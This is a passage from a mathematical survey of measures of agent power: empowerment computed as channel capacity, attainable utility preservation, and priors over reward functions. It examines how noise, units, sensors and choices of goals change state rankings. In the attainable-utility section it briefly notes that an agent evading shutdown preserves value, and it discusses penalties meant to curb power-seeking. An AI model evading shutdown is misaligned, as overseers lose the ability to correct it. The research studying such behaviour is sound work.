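The tone device has a range of 1 to 3 kilohertz in its first state and 10 to 15 kilohertz in its second. If an instrument measures the frequency with an error spread evenly over 0.1 kilohertz, the first state has $\log_2 21 = 4.39$ bits of empowerment and the second has $\log_2 51 = 5.67$ bits. Both figures stay the same on a logarithmic scale, because changing the scale transforms the error along with the readings. If the error is instead about 1% of the frequency, the first state has about 6.8 bits and the second about 5.4. The ranking reverses because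 the instrument's error is different, not because the scale changed.

Noise also deals with coordinates that the agent barely influences. A direction in which the agent has no influence adds 0 bits to its empowerment, so a 10-metre line of reachable states gets a sensible score, which log-volume doesn't give it. With uniform noise in each direction, a square with 1-millimetre sides has a higher capacity than the line only if the noise is less than about 0.1 micrometres wide.

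### The linear channel with Gaussian noise

There is no general formula for the capacity of a continuous channel. The standard approach, which Salge and colleagues call the quasi-linear Gaussian approximation, replaces the true channel by one that has an exact solution:

$$S = TA + Z.$$

Here $A$ is the vector of the agent's actions, $S$ is the outcome, and $Z$ is Gaussian noise independent of the actions. The matrix $T$, which depends on the agent's starting state, gives how far each coordinate of the outcome moves per unit of each action.

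Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, obtain $T$ by following the path the system would take without control and calculating how a small push at each step would change the later states. For a pendulum 1 metre long, a kick that adds 1 radian per second changes the angle half a second later by about 0.73 radians near the upright position, where gravity amplifies the change, but by only about 0.32 radians near the lowest position. With the same noise in both places, the agent has more distinguishable outcomes near the upright position.

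**The power constraint.** If actions could be arbitrarily large, the agent could space them so far apart that noise no longer mattered, and the capacity would again be infinite. The usual remedy is a power constraint, $\mathbb{E}|A|^2 \le P$, which caps the mean square size of the actions. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this quadratic form because it makes the problem solvable. A robot's motor is more likely to have a fixed minimum and maximum, but they knew of no direct method for that case with several inputs and correlated noise. The constraint also requires common units for the actions. To add the squares of a thrust and a rudder angle, for example, someone must first decide how many degrees to treat as equivalent to one newton.

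**One action and one outcome.** Let $S = \sigma A + Z$, where $\sigma$ is the gain and the noise has a variance of 1. A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has a differential entropy of $\frac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$, and no other variable with that variance has more. The variance of $\sigma A$ is $\sigma^2$ times the variance of $A$, so $S$ has a variance of at most $\sigma^2 P + 1$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

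$$C = \tfrac12\log_2(1 + \sigma^2 P).$$

**Several actions and outcomes.** The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $T = U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrix $V^\top$ rotates the actions (possibly with a reflection), $\Sigma$ stretches each direction by a factor $\sigma_i$, known as a singular value, and $U$ rotates the result. Neither rotation changes the mutual information, because both are invertible, and rotating the actions leaves their total power the same. Noise that is independent and equally strong in every direction also looks the same after a rotation. The channel therefore splits into separate channels with gains $\sigma_i$ that share the power:

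$$C = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2\left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right).$$

**Water-filling.** The benefit of a little more power in channel $i$ is proportional to $1/(P_i + 1/\sigma_i^2)$. At the optimum, this must be the same for every channel that receives power, because otherwise the agent could gain by moving some power from one channel to another. Hence

$$P_i = \max\left(\mu - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\ 0\right),$$

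where the level $\mu$ is such that the shares add up to $P$. One can picture a tank whose floor has a height of $1/\sigma_i^2$ in section $i$. Water poured into the tank fills the deepest section first and reaches a shallower one only when the level rises above its floor. A direction with a small gain gets no power until the budget is large.

**Correlated noise.** The noise may vary in size between coordinates, and its components may be correlated. Let $K$ be its covariance matrix. Multiplying the outcome by $K^{-1/2}$ is another invertible relabelling, which makes the noise independent with variance 1 and replaces $T$ by $K^{-1/2}T$. The gains in the formula are then the singular values of $K^{-1/2}T$, which measure the effect of actions in units of the noise. If some direction the agent can influence has no noise, $K$ has no inverse and the capacity is infinite.

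Several papers leave out the squares in the capacity formula. Salge and colleagues print $\sigma_i P_i$ and describe $\sigma_i$ as a singular value. So do Tiomkin and colleagues, who write $\rho_i$ for the singular values, and Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), who train a neural network to estimate the matrix in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. The method comes from radio engineering, where Telatar derived the capacity of links with several antennas in *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels*. Loyka's lecture notes, *Smart Antennas* (2015), state that the power gain of each channel is the square of the singular value. The units confirm this. If the outcome is in metres, $\sigma_i^2 P_i$ is in square metres, like the variance of the noise, so their ratio has no unit. Without the square, a unit remains inside the logarithm.

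### The strip and the square with noise

In the running example, let state A have gains of 10 and 0.1 and state B have gains of 2 and 2, in metres per unit of action. Actions of a given total size then reach an ellipse with the strip's proportions from A and one with the square's proportions from B, and B's ellipse has four times the area of A's. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction.

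At $P = 1$, all of A's power goes into its long direction, because the floors of its tank are at 0.01 and 100. Its capacity is $\frac12\log_2 101 = 3.33$ bits. State B splits its power equally and gets $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. More power, or less noise, changes the ranking. The scores depend only on the ratio of $P$ to the noise variance, so the table also gives the noise standard deviation that would produce the same scores at $P = 1$.

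| $P$ with noise of 1 m | Equivalent noise at $P = 1$ | State A (bits) | State B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 3.33 | 1.58 |
| 24 | 0.204 m | 5.61 | 5.61 |
| 100 | 0.1 m | 6.64 | 7.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 m | 12.30 | 14.29 |

The two states tie at $P = 24$, with $\log_2 49$ bits each. Up to $P = 99.99$, the width of A's range contributes nothing to its score, much as the strip's width didn't affect the count when the grid cells were wider than the strip. When $P$ is very large, the power is split almost equally among all directions, and the gap between the states approaches $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the logarithm of the ratio of the areas.

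Without the squares, the two states would tie at $P = 8$, so the misprinted formula ranks them wrongly for every $P$ between 8 and 24. The gap would also approach 1 bit, which does not match the ratio of the areas.

Salge and colleagues found the same kind of ranking reversal in a simulated pendulum and called it an inversion. With a weak motor, the lowest position has low empowerment. With a stronger motor and a long time step, a ridge of locally maximal empowerment appears around that position, and a controller that always chooses the action leading to the highest empowerment may leave the pendulum hanging there. They attribute the inversion to the smaller gains, which matter only at higher power.

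They think this makes some sense, since an agent with a strong motor can reach the relevant states from the bottom and has less need to balance at the top. This interpretation is reasonable if $P$ describes a real motor. If the modeller picks $P$ for convenience, the ranking depends on that choice, as it did on the grid size.

### Small noise and volume

The 2-bit limit is a special case of a more general result. Let the outcome be $g(A) + \varepsilon Z$, where $g$ may be nonlinear, and let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of points that $g$ can produce. Assume that $\mathcal{R}$ is closed and bounded with positive volume $\lambda(\mathcal{R})$, that the agent can use any distribution over its actions, and that the noise never moves the outcome by more than $\varepsilon$.

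The agent can choose its actions so that $g(A)$ is uniform over $\mathcal{R}$, which gives an entropy of $\log_2\lambda(\mathcal{R})$. Independent noise can't reduce this entropy. At the same time, every noisy outcome lies in $\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon$, the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathcal{R}$, so the entropy can't exceed $\log_2\lambda(\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon)$. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

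$$\log_2\lambda(\mathcal{R}) - H_{\text{diff}}(\varepsilon Z)\ \le\ C\ \le\ \log_2\lambda(\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon) - H_{\text{diff}}(\varepsilon Z).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the two volumes converge. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, but its tails matter less and less, and the limit is the same. In $n$ dimensions with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$,

$$C \approx \log_2\frac{\lambda(\mathcal{R})}{\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)^n}.$$

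The capacity approaches the logarithm of the number of cells that would fill the reachable set, where each cell has sides of about 4.13 standard deviations of the noise. A grid can therefore approximate a noisy channel fairly well if its cells are about this size and the reachable set is large compared with a cell.

The original strip and square show how quickly the approximation improves. Suppose the errors in each direction are independent and spread evenly over a width $w$.

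| Error width $w$ | Strip (bits) | Square (bits) | Square's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.56 | 3.17 | −0.39 |
| 0.1 m | 7.66 | 8.78 | 1.13 |
| 0.01 m | 13.43 | 15.30 | 1.88 |
| 0.001 m | 19.95 | 21.93 | 1.99 |

The approximation is poor unless the error is much narrower than the strip. The same agent may therefore have a capacity close to its log-volume in a wide hall but not in a narrow passage.

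This result bears on the argument that Daubt and Redder give for using log-volume in C-STEP, namely that equal noise everywhere leaves the ranking unchanged. In their appendix, they add Gaussian noise $W_\varepsilon$ with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ to a deterministic outcome $g(s,A)$ and write the capacity as

$$\max_{p(a)} H_{\text{diff}}(g(s,A)) - \log\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\right).$$

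The second term is the same for every state, so it does not affect the ranking. The first term should be the entropy of the noisy outcome, $g(s,A) + W_\varepsilon$, which depends on both the noise and the shape of the reachable set. The first term as written matches this entropy only as the noise vanishes.

With noise of 1 metre in two dimensions, their formula would give −4.09 bits for the strip and −2.09 bits for the square, although a capacity is never negative. It would also wrongly rank the square above the strip. In the square, each coordinate stays within 1 metre of the centre, so its mean square is at most 1 and its capacity is at most half a bit, which limits the total to 1 bit. In the strip, positions distributed uniformly along its length already convey at least 1.39 bits, by the entropy power inequality (a standard lower limit on the entropy of a sum). The strip therefore has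 the higher capacity, even though the noise is the same in both states.

C-STEP may still be a good approximation for a drone that has metres of free space around it and knows its position to within a centimetre or two. It is least reliable in narrow gaps, where a safety score matters most.

If the noise differs between states, the ranking can change even in the limit of small noise. Doubling the noise in both directions subtracts 2 bits from a state's score. If gusts of wind made the noise around state B twice as large as around state A, B's lead would vanish, however small the noise was in both places. If the noise varies within a reachable set, each region counts in proportion to the number of noise cells it holds, a weighting related to the Jeffreys prior.

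### Where the noise comes from

A deterministic simulation has no noise of its own, so the researcher has to add it and choose its level. If the noise is small compared with the distance between outcomes, every action counts as distinct and all scores are close to the maximum. If it is large, the outcomes become hard to tell apart and the scores are again uninformative. Jung and colleagues had no principled way to choose the level, so they set the noise, the horizon and the time step for each task by trial and error.

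Their settings also show how the choice of units can affect the noise without being noticed. For the pendulum, they used a variance of 0.01 for both the angle in radians and the angular velocity in radians per second, which gives standard deviations of 5.7 degrees and 0.1 radians per second. If they had used the same number but measured angular velocity in revolutions per minute, the noise in that coordinate would have been about a tenth as large. For a simulated bicycle, they used a variance of 0.001 in all four coordinates, so the lean and handlebar angles each had a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees. That is 15% of the 12-degree lean at which the bicycle counts as fallen, but only about 2% of the 80 degrees that the handlebar can turn to either side. Tiomkin and colleagues likewise use standard Gaussian noise for a pendulum whose state they measure in radians and radians per second.

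Assuming equal noise in every coordinate can decide the ranking, even though the assumption looks neutral. In the running example at $P = 1$, state A had 3.33 bits and state B had 1.58. If a modeller measures the crosswise position in centimetres and again sets the standard deviation to 1 in each coordinate, the gains become 10 and 10 for A, and 2 and 200 for B, and the scores become 5.67 bits for A and 7.97 for B. The ranking reversed because the crosswise noise fell from 1 metre to 1 centimetre, which the modeller may not have noticed. Changing the units while keeping the same physical noise would have left the scores unchanged.

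Defenders of empowerment can reply that a real agent's sensors determine the noise. A laser rangefinder has a measurable error in metres, and a gyroscope has one in degrees per second. If the crosswise error really is 1 metre, it becomes 100 centimetres when the units change, and the scores stay the same. Jung and colleagues suggest interpreting their artificial noise as limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors, which they consider a natural assumption for a physical robot.

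This reply removes the arbitrary units, but it also makes the score depend on what the agent can perceive. Salge and colleagues accept this, since they intend empowerment to measure both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. But it has odd consequences if empowerment is used to measure power alone. Replacing a position sensor that has a 1-metre error with one that has a 0.1-metre error moves the running example from the first row of its table to the third and puts B ahead of A, although the agent can reach the same places as before. Similarly, an agent that knocks over a vase but never senses the result has no empowerment over the vase.

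Motor noise does not depend on the sensors, but empowerment computed with it may not distinguish between states. Suppose that the disturbance $W$ enters together with the action, so that $S = T(A + W)$, and that $T$ has an inverse. Multiplying $S$ by $T^{-1}$ recovers $A + W$, in which the gains no longer appear. If the disturbance has the same distribution everywhere, all states get the same score, because a state that amplifies the agent's actions amplifies the disturbance equally. For example, with a variance of 1 in each of two directions and $P = 1$, the strip and the square both have 0.58 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore consider observation noise essential for comparing states.

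*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats other agents' actions as interference that adds to the noise in each agent's own channel. The agents take turns choosing the best distribution of actions given the others' distributions, until none can improve its score by changing its own. If another agent's pushes added a variance of 99 to the lengthwise position in state A, on top of the existing 1, the gain of 10 would shrink to 1 in units of the noise. At $P = 1$, A's score would fall from 3.33 bits to 0.5. The noise scale therefore depends on how strong the other agents are and on what the modeller assumes they will do.

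### Which coordinates the agent senses

Even a known sensor error leaves open which quantities to include. Shah and colleagues make this choice explicit with a sensor matrix $C$ that selects the parts of the future state $X$ that the agent seeks to control. The sensed outcome is $Y = CX$ plus observation noise with covariance $\Sigma_z$. For a single agent, the empowerment is approximately

$$\max_{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_u \le P}\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\det\left(CF\Sigma_uF^\top C^\top + \Sigma_z\right)}{\det\Sigma_z},$$

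where $F$ plays the role of $T$ and $\Sigma_u$ is the covariance of the actions. This form gives the squared singular values automatically, since $F$ appears twice. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the agent senses the full state.

In the running example, $C$ alone can determine which state ranks higher. If the agent senses only its lengthwise position, the gains are 10 for state A and 2 for state B, and A ranks higher at every $P$. If it senses only its crosswise position, the gains are 0.1 and 2, and B always ranks higher. At $P = 100$, A scores 6.64 bits with the first sensor and 0.5 with the second, while B scores 4.32 with either. Scaling the entries of $C$ is like changing units. Multiplying a row by 100 without adjusting $\Sigma_z$ has the same effect as making the noise in that reading 100 times smaller.

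Shah and colleagues tested the method on two linked pendulums and on a simulated flock of 125 agents. Each member of the flock moves at constant speed, tends to align with its neighbours, and can control how it turns. In both systems the sensor measured only the agent's angle, so a flock member's empowerment measures control over its heading, not over its position. When each member maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams that moved in opposite directions. Without this control, the flock soon settled on a common heading.

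They contrast this with an earlier model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, in which agents maximise the number of different views they could have in the future, and the flock stays together and aligned. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two models also differ in their actions, their dynamics and the way they count futures, and the flock experiment did not vary the sensor alone. The formula is stronger evidence, since different choices of $C$ can reverse a ranking even when the dynamics, the power constraint and the noise in each reading are identical.

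## Attainable utility: letting goals set the scale

Empowerment depends on which quantities the modeller includes in the sensor, and the formula gives no reason to include one rather than another. Goals can provide a reason, because a difference in room temperature or a micrometre's difference in position matters to an agent's power if some goal depends on it, and otherwise doesn't. Turner and colleagues adopt a prominent philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power because it is useful for many purposes, and a person in restraints has little power because most goals become harder to pursue. On this view, two outcomes differ only to the extent that some goal assigns them different values.

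Several oddities of the other scores then disappear. In the warmed-room example, the extra warming adds almost nothing to any optimal value if every reward function in the prior is almost flat over a tenth of a degree. A reward function can also depend on whether a vase is intact, even if the agent never senses it. Changing coordinates doesn't affect the score, provided each situation keeps the same reward. The modeller now needs a measure on goals instead of one on states.

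### Penalising changes in attainable value

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops attainable utility preservation, a method meant to prevent side effects that designers forgot to penalise, such as a factory robot breaking equipment on its way to a target. Designers can't fully specify the correct reward function, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

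The designers choose a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the largest expected discounted return under $R_i$ if the agent starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\lambda$ times this penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes it more cautious. In the first version of the method, Turner divides the penalty by the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so that multiplying all auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the penalty.

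The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that evades shutdown keeps value it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The penalty therefore measures how much an action changes the agent's abilities, while the average of the attainable values measures how much ability the agent has.

The choice of auxiliary rewards acts as a measure on goals. Suppose one auxiliary reward is the agent's final lengthwise position, in metres from the centre of the region it can reach, and another is its final crosswise position. From state A, the agent can get 5 from the first reward and 0.05 from the second. From state B, it can get 1 from each. An action that takes it from A to B changes the two values by 4 and 0.95, for a penalty of 4.95 before scaling, and the total attainable value falls from 5.05 to 2. If the set instead contains five copies of the crosswise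 reward, the total is 5.25 from A and 6 from B, so B now ranks above A.

Multiplying the crosswise reward by five has the same effect as including it five times. This is awkward because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so we can't infer the right magnitude from an agent's behaviour. Dividing by the total corrects for the magnitude of the whole set, but not for the magnitude of one goal relative to another.

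Turner first tested the method in five small gridworlds. Each auxiliary function gave every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. With 30 such functions, an agent that could plan ahead avoided the side effect in all five worlds, and as few as five functions could be enough for an agent without a model of its world. Turner takes this as a sign that optimal values are correlated across reward functions, since otherwise it would take an enormous number of random functions to find one that resembled the correct goal. The result suggests that in a small world it matters little which functions are drawn. It doesn't test the choice of prior, because all the functions were drawn from the same prior.

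That prior was impractical in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can disturb patterns of living cells. Learning the optimal values of such irregular functions would have taken far too much data. Turner instead used a single auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. A second version used a random projection of the view. On a task with randomly appearing cells, the first version caused 39% of the side effects that an agent without a penalty caused, and the second caused 52%. On a task of removing cells, the first version prevented a quarter of the side effects and the second prevented none.

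The choice of auxiliary reward thus made a practical difference. The goals themselves may not explain all of it, because the agent also had to learn the value of each reward, and a more regular reward is easier to learn.

### No uniform distribution over reward functions

With $n$ states and rewards between 0 and 1, treating all reward functions as equally likely has a clear meaning. Each reward function is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and a uniform distribution gives each part of the cube a probability equal to its volume.

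A reward function on an interval assigns a reward to each of infinitely many points, so the space of such functions has infinitely many dimensions. A uniform measure on this space should at least be shift-invariant, which means that adding the same function to every member of a set doesn't change the set's measure. No probability distribution on this space is shift-invariant.

The distance between two functions here is the root-mean-square difference between their values. Any two sine waves with different whole numbers of half-cycles across the interval, each with a root-mean-square height of 1/2, are about 0.71 apart, so balls of radius 1/4 around them don't overlap. There are infinitely many of these balls, they all fit inside the ball of radius 1 around the zero function, and shift-invariance gives them the same size. If that size is positive, the unit ball has infinite size. If it is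 zero, the whole space has size zero, because a sequence of such balls can cover it. Neither case allows a probability distribution, which needs a total of 1. Restricting the rewards to a bounded range is enough with finitely many states, but here it still leaves infinitely many directions to shift in.

*Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, a post by the AI Alignment Forum contributor jacek, faces a similar problem at the level of priors. It objects to how Turner and colleagues use reshuffled rewards to define "most" priors. It argues that "most" should mean that a state wins with probability above 1/2 under some broad distribution over priors. It also argues that the shuffles ignore the structure of the environment, since any state can swap rewards with any other.

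For finitely many states, jacek proves that the question is well defined, meaning that the set of priors that give one state more POWER than another has a probability. The difference between the two states' POWER under a prior is the average of a fixed function of the rewards. That function is built from maxima of finitely many linear functions, so it is regular enough for the probability to exist.

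The post lacks a good distribution over priors, and jacek describes two failed attempts to find one. The first picks a reward function uniformly at random and uses the prior that assigns it probability 1, which reduces the question to how often a random reward function favours the first state. The second uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions, centred on the uniform distribution. On average it gives each set of reward functions the same probability as the uniform distribution does, but it generates only distributions concentrated on separate points.

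In the comments, jacek explains why there is no uniform measure by cutting a cube in half along each of its $n$ dimensions. Each piece gets a share of $2^{-n}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. This alone does not rule out a uniform measure, because an infinite sequence of independent uniform rewards has a probability distribution in which each such piece has probability zero. The argument with the waves is stronger because it uses a distance between functions.

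The same discussion offers three options. The first is to merge reward functions that are equivalent for making decisions, which would shrink the space. The second is to require less symmetry, since shifting the reward of a single state can change the optimal policy, and it isn't obvious that a measure should ignore such a shift. The third is to accept a prior that isn't shift-invariant. A commenter doubted that abstract Wiener spaces, a general framework for Gaussian distributions over functions, would be enough on their own, and suspected that the missing structure reflects the physical world or a preference for simple goals. The priors researchers use in practice give up shift-invariance, so each involves a choice.

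### Independent rewards and the splitting of states

Ji and colleagues use a prior that gives each state $s$ an independent Gaussian reward with mean 0 and variance $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution over states. The rarer a state is under $b$, the more widely its reward varies.

Suppose there are two states and $b$ gives each a probability of 1/2, so each reward has a variance of 2. An agent that spends shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of its (discounted) time in the two states has a mean reward of $p_1r_1+p_2r_2$. Over the prior, the variance of this mean reward is

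$$2p_1^2+2p_2^2.$$

Now split each state into two halves. Each half has a probability of 1/4 under $b$, so its reward has a variance of 4. The agent divides its time equally between the halves of each state, which gives shares of $p_1/2$, $p_1/2$, $p_2/2$ and $p_2/2$. The variance is then

$$4\left(2\cdot\frac{p_1^2}{4}+2\cdot\frac{p_2^2}{4}\right)=2p_1^2+2p_2^2,$$

the same as before. If every reward had a variance of 1 instead, the split would reduce the variance from $p_1^2+p_2^2$ to half of that, because the agent would average over more independent rewards. The $1/b$ scaling also works for uneven splits, as long as the agent divides its time between the parts in proportion to $b$.

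This scaling makes the return of a fixed policy independent of how the states are described. That deals with Thorstad's worry about how a modeller lists the states, but only if the agent can't choose between the new parts when a state is split. Suppose the agent can settle in whichever state it likes best. With two states, it expects a reward of 0.80. If each state is split in half and the agent can choose among the four halves, it expects 2.06, and further splitting raises the figure again.

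The reference distribution also affects the ranking. Suppose $b$ gives two states a probability of 0.1 each and two others 0.4 each. An agent that can choose between the two rare states expects a reward of 1.78, while one that can choose between the two common states expects 0.89. Both have two options, but the prior gives the rare states more extreme rewards.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, calls this the white noise prior and uses it to train agents for tasks that nobody has specified yet. The reference distribution there is $\rho$, the distribution of states in the training data. In a continuum, rewards are meaningful only for regions, not for individual points. The total reward in a region, with each cell weighted by its share of $\rho$, has a variance equal to the region's share of $\rho$, however small the cells are.

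*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) points out that states sampled uniformly from a continuous space may be irrelevant or unrealistic, which is a reason to use the data instead. A random setting of a robot's joints, for instance, might put its arm through its own body. The data exclude such states, but they also reflect how someone happened to explore. Under this prior, an agent gets extra credit for access to places the explorer rarely visited.

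Goals of reaching a single state need a similar correction. Ollivier's goal-reaching prior picks a target from $\rho$ and puts a reward of $1/\rho$ there and 0 everywhere else. Without the factor $1/\rho$, all values would typically be zero in a continuum, as graded reachability was. With it, $\rho$ cancels out of the average. For an agent that acts once and lands at $y$ with density $p(y|a)$, the average optimal value is

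$$\int \rho(y)\,\frac{1}{\rho(y)}\,\max_a p(y|a)\,dy=\int\max_a p(y|a)\,dy,$$

provided that $\rho$ is positive wherever the agent can land. If the disturbance is uniform over a width of 1 metre in each direction, this gives 12.1 for state A and 9 for state B. With a width of 0.1 metres it gives 202 and 441. The disturbance has reversed the ranking, as it did for empowerment. A goal that requires an exact point has no scale of its own, so the noise sets the scale again.

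### Random linear goals

The simplest goals with some regularity are linear. Let the reward for ending at position $x$ be $g\cdot x$, where the two components of $g$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each goal is then to go as far as possible in the direction of $g$, and the length of $g$ is the reward per metre in that direction.

In a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, centred on the origin, the best point for a given goal is a corner. Its reward is $\frac a2|g_1|+\frac b2|g_2|$. The average of $|g_1|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.798, and the same holds for $|g_2|$, so the average optimal value is

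$$\frac{a+b}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.399\,(a+b).$$

This is the Gaussian width of the rectangle, the expected maximum of a random Gaussian linear function over a set. Moving the rectangle doesn't change the width, because the shift adds a term that averages to zero. The width is 4.03 for state A, with sides of 10 and 0.1 metres, and 1.60 for state B, with sides of 2 metres. State A has the larger width even though it has the smaller volume.

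For convex regions in the plane, the Gaussian width is proportional to the perimeter and does not depend on area. A strip of zero width has no area but still scores 3.99. Holes and dents don't affect the score either, because a linear goal has the same maximum over a region as over its convex hull. An agent that can reach only the edge of the square scores as much as one that can reach all of it. This is reasonable if every goal is to get as far as possible in some direction, but not if some goals lie in the middle.

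Ji and colleagues obtain a Gaussian width in a more general setting. An agent's return is linear in the share of time it spends in each state, even when the rewards aren't linear in position. Under their prior, the average return of the best available behaviour is therefore the Gaussian width of a set of visit distributions, after rescaling by $b$. In the running example, the set contains positions instead, and distances in metres affect the score. In the general setting, the rewards are drawn independently for each state, regardless of which states are close together.

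Under the linear prior, as with the auxiliary rewards, the ranking depends on the relative weight of the two kinds of goal. If a metre crosswise is typically worth $w$ times as much as a metre lengthwise, the scores become $0.399(10+0.1w)$ for A and $0.399(2+2w)$ for B. They tie at $w=4.21$, and B ranks higher when $w$ is larger. The modeller's choice of units can therefore change the ranking, since writing the crosswise position in centimetres without changing the prior amounts to setting $w=100$.

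Whether a goal is linear depends on the coordinate. For the two states of the tone device, goals linear in frequency give scores of 0.80 and 1.99, while goals linear in pitch, the logarithm of frequency, give 0.44 and 0.16. Each prior gives the same scores in any coordinates, but someone has to decide whether goals for sound depend on frequency or pitch. Evidence about listeners can inform that decision, whereas no such evidence supported the choice of coordinates for volume.

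### The length scale of a goal

Goals with a length scale $\ell$, the distance over which the reward changes appreciably, lie between independent rewards and linear ones. One simple prior divides the plane into square patches of side $\ell$ and gives each patch an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1. All points in a patch have the same reward, so however fine the agent's position and control are, its score is $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of patches it can reach. POWER gave the same score with grid size $h=\ell$, so with this prior the ranking of A and B changes with $\ell$ exactly as it did with $h$.

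Smooth random functions, which lack the patches' artificial edges, behave in much the same way. Suppose the reward at each point is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between two points a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$. If $\ell$ is much larger than the region, the reward is nearly linear across it, and the score is about $0.399(a+b)/\ell$. At $\ell=100$ metres, this gives 0.040 for A and 0.016 for B. If $\ell$ is much smaller than the strip's width, the region contains many nearly independent patches, and the score depends mainly on area. At $\ell=1$ centimetre, a standard approximation for the maximum of a smooth random function gives about 4.1 for A and 4.5 for B.

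The length scale $\ell$ thus has the same effect as the grid size $h$, but it is a property of the goals, not of the model. If a delivery robot only needs to get within a metre of a door, $\ell$ is about a metre, and refining the simulation doesn't change that. If nobody knows which goals the agent might have, $\ell$ is as arbitrary as $h$.

Distance in metres isn't the only way to make rewards smooth. Ollivier's second prior, based on what mathematicians call a Dirichlet norm, favours reward functions that differ little between successive states in the data. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\|r\|^2_{\mathrm{Dir}}/2)$, where

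$$\|r\|^2_{\mathrm{Dir}}=\mathbb{E}\left[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t)^2\right]$$

and the averages run over the data. Two states have similar rewards if the agent often moves directly between them, so points on opposite sides of a wall can have very different rewards even if they are close together. No one has to choose units for distance, but the constant $\alpha$ still sets a scale. Along a line, for data from a random walk with short steps of length $\delta$, the rewards are correlated over a distance of about $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$. With steps of 10 centimetres and $\alpha=0.01$, that distance is 1 metre.

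Some researchers mix several scales. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) trains agents on equal parts of single-state goals, random linear functions and random neural networks, which lie between the other two in complexity. The paper treats the prior as a design choice and suggests adjusting it given any knowledge of the later tasks. A mixture reduces the risk of missing the relevant scale altogether, but the weights still affect the ranking. For example, if random linear goals are mixed with fine patchwork goals, whether A or B ranks higher depends on the share and magnitude of each kind of goal.

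### Goals as regions

Goals can also be regions of the state space, as they are for Heitzig and Potham. The formula for their individual power, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* presents it, is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}C(s,g)^\zeta.$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a finite family of goals, and $C(s,g)$ is the probability that the person attains $g$ from state $s$ when pursuing it, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how the person would actually behave, which may not be optimal.

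Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Relabelling the goals or adding unreachable ones must not change the score, and the scores of independent situations must add up. Another axiom requires a preference for reliable attainment, which forces the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1. With $\zeta=1$, a person who is certain to attain one goal and a person who has a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals both score 0 bits. With $\zeta=2$, the first still scores 0, but the second scores −1. Larger exponents give less credit for a wide range of uncertain prospects.

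The sum gives every goal the same weight, so the score depends on how finely someone divides the goals. If each goal region consists of $k$ parts and the person can attain any chosen part as reliably as the whole, replacing each goal with its parts multiplies the sum by $k$. This adds $\log_2 k$ to every state's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Other divisions can change it. In the running example, suppose that the strip and the square don't overlap, that each goal is to enter a particular cell of a one-metre grid, and that the agent always succeeds if it can reach any point in the cell.

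| Family of goals | State A (bits) | State B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One-metre cells | 3.32 | 2.00 |
| Each cell cut into 5 slices across the strip's length | 5.64 | 4.32 |
| Only the cells in the square cut into 5 slices | 3.32 | 4.32 |
| Each cell cut into 100 cells of 0.1 metres | 6.64 | 8.64 |

Cutting every cell into five slices adds 2.32 bits to both scores. Cutting only the cells in the square puts B ahead. Cutting every cell into 100 smaller ones, as in the last row, still reverses the ranking, because the agent can reach only 10 of the 100 in each large cell from A, but all 100 from B.

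The effect of a split also depends on how precisely the person can control which part they attain. If they can attain each part with only a fraction $q$ of the probability of attaining the whole, splitting the goal into $k$ parts adds $\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 q$ bits to the score. Suppose a person is certain to attain a single goal from either of two states, so both states score 0 bits, and the goal is then split into four parts with $\zeta=2$. The first state now scores 2 bits if the person can choose which part to attain from it, and the second scores −2 bits if the person ends up in a random part, with each equally likely.

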